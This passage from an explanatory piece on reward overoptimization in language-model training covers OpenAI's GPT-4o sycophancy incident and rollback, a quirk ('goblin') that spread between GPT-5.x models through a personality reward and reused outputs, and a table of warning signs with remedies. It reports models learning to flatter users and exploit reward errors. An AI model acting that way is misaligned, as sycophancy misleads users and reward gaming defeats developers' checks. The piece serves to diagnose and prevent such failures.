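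The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers. The company did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

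The update generally scored well on fixed test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the users' response was positive.

The live comparison was a poor check on this change because it shared the new reward's likely bias toward agreeable answers. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between responses and usage, so a policy that had learned to please users would do well on both the comparison and the reward.

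A more accurate model of user reactions would not have solved this. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether users would give a response a "love" reaction. The reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of these reactions across ten past updates of a language model. But the paper warns that the score mainly captures positive tone, and recommends using it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

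By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavior problems block a launch even when user metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

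According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI also trained its later models directly against sycophancy by scoring responses for it and using the score as a reward. This resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose. On fixed test conversations, the average sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. If similar graders supplied both the reward and these measurements, some of the improvement could be overoptimization.

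In May 2025, OpenAI also said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of release testing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 update, adds tests for emotional reliance.

### A habit that spread between models

Outputs reused in training can carry a quirk from one model to the next even after the developer has removed its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless case in which the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models used it even more.

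The source was a reward for following an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI found the responsible reward by comparing responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward scored responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

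The habit also grew in responses written without the personality, and some of the models' outputs became fine-tuning data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, but it had begun training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Restarting from an original model protects against such a habit only if that model's training data are free of it.

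### Reading the warning signs

Overoptimization does not show in the reward itself. A held-out judge helps detect it if the judge uses different training data and a different pretrained network from the reward model. The judge may still share the labelers' biases, so people who did not supply the training labels should also compare some responses. These checks need to continue throughout training, because Google DeepMind's early online runs improved for a while before they collapsed.

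Counting words, lists and stock phrases requires no labels. If the share of answers containing lists rises from 8% to 12%, 1,000 responses from each policy are enough to show that the change is probably real. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, training commonly shifted the length or format of answers, even with ensembles, though such a shift is not always harmful.

Diversity is harder to interpret. Roe and colleagues measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It rose at first as the DPO models' traits grew, and it dropped sharply only in the three runs where coherence did too. High diversity therefore does not rule out a growing bias. A sharp fall is a reason to intervene before the next round, because a policy that has almost stopped writing normal answers may not recover.

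Low accuracy on fresh comparisons can be harmless, since the pairs may simply have become closer calls.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises while a held-out judge's score stalls or falls | The policy is exploiting errors specific to the reward model | Go back to the checkpoint the judge scored highest, have people compare it with later ones, and retrain the reward model on those comparisons |
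| Length, format or a stock phrase drifts | Labels, pretraining or one part of the reward favors the feature, or reused outputs contain it | Compare the scores of responses with and without the feature under each reward, then fix that reward and filter reused data |
| Responses to the same prompt become alike | Optimization has gone too far, or several rounds have built on the latest policy | Restart from the original model, measure the KL penalty from it, and collect responses from several policies |
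| The reward model is inaccurate on fresh comparisons | The policy has moved, the pairs are closer calls, the guidelines have changed, or the reward model learned clues specific to old batches | Retest on pairs where several labelers agree; if accuracy is still low, check for changed guidelines and batch-specific clues, then retrain on fresh pairs and consider shorter rounds |
| Users approve of a new model but expert testers object | The reward and the user test share a bias | Delay the release, turn the objection into a test, and run it on the old and new models |
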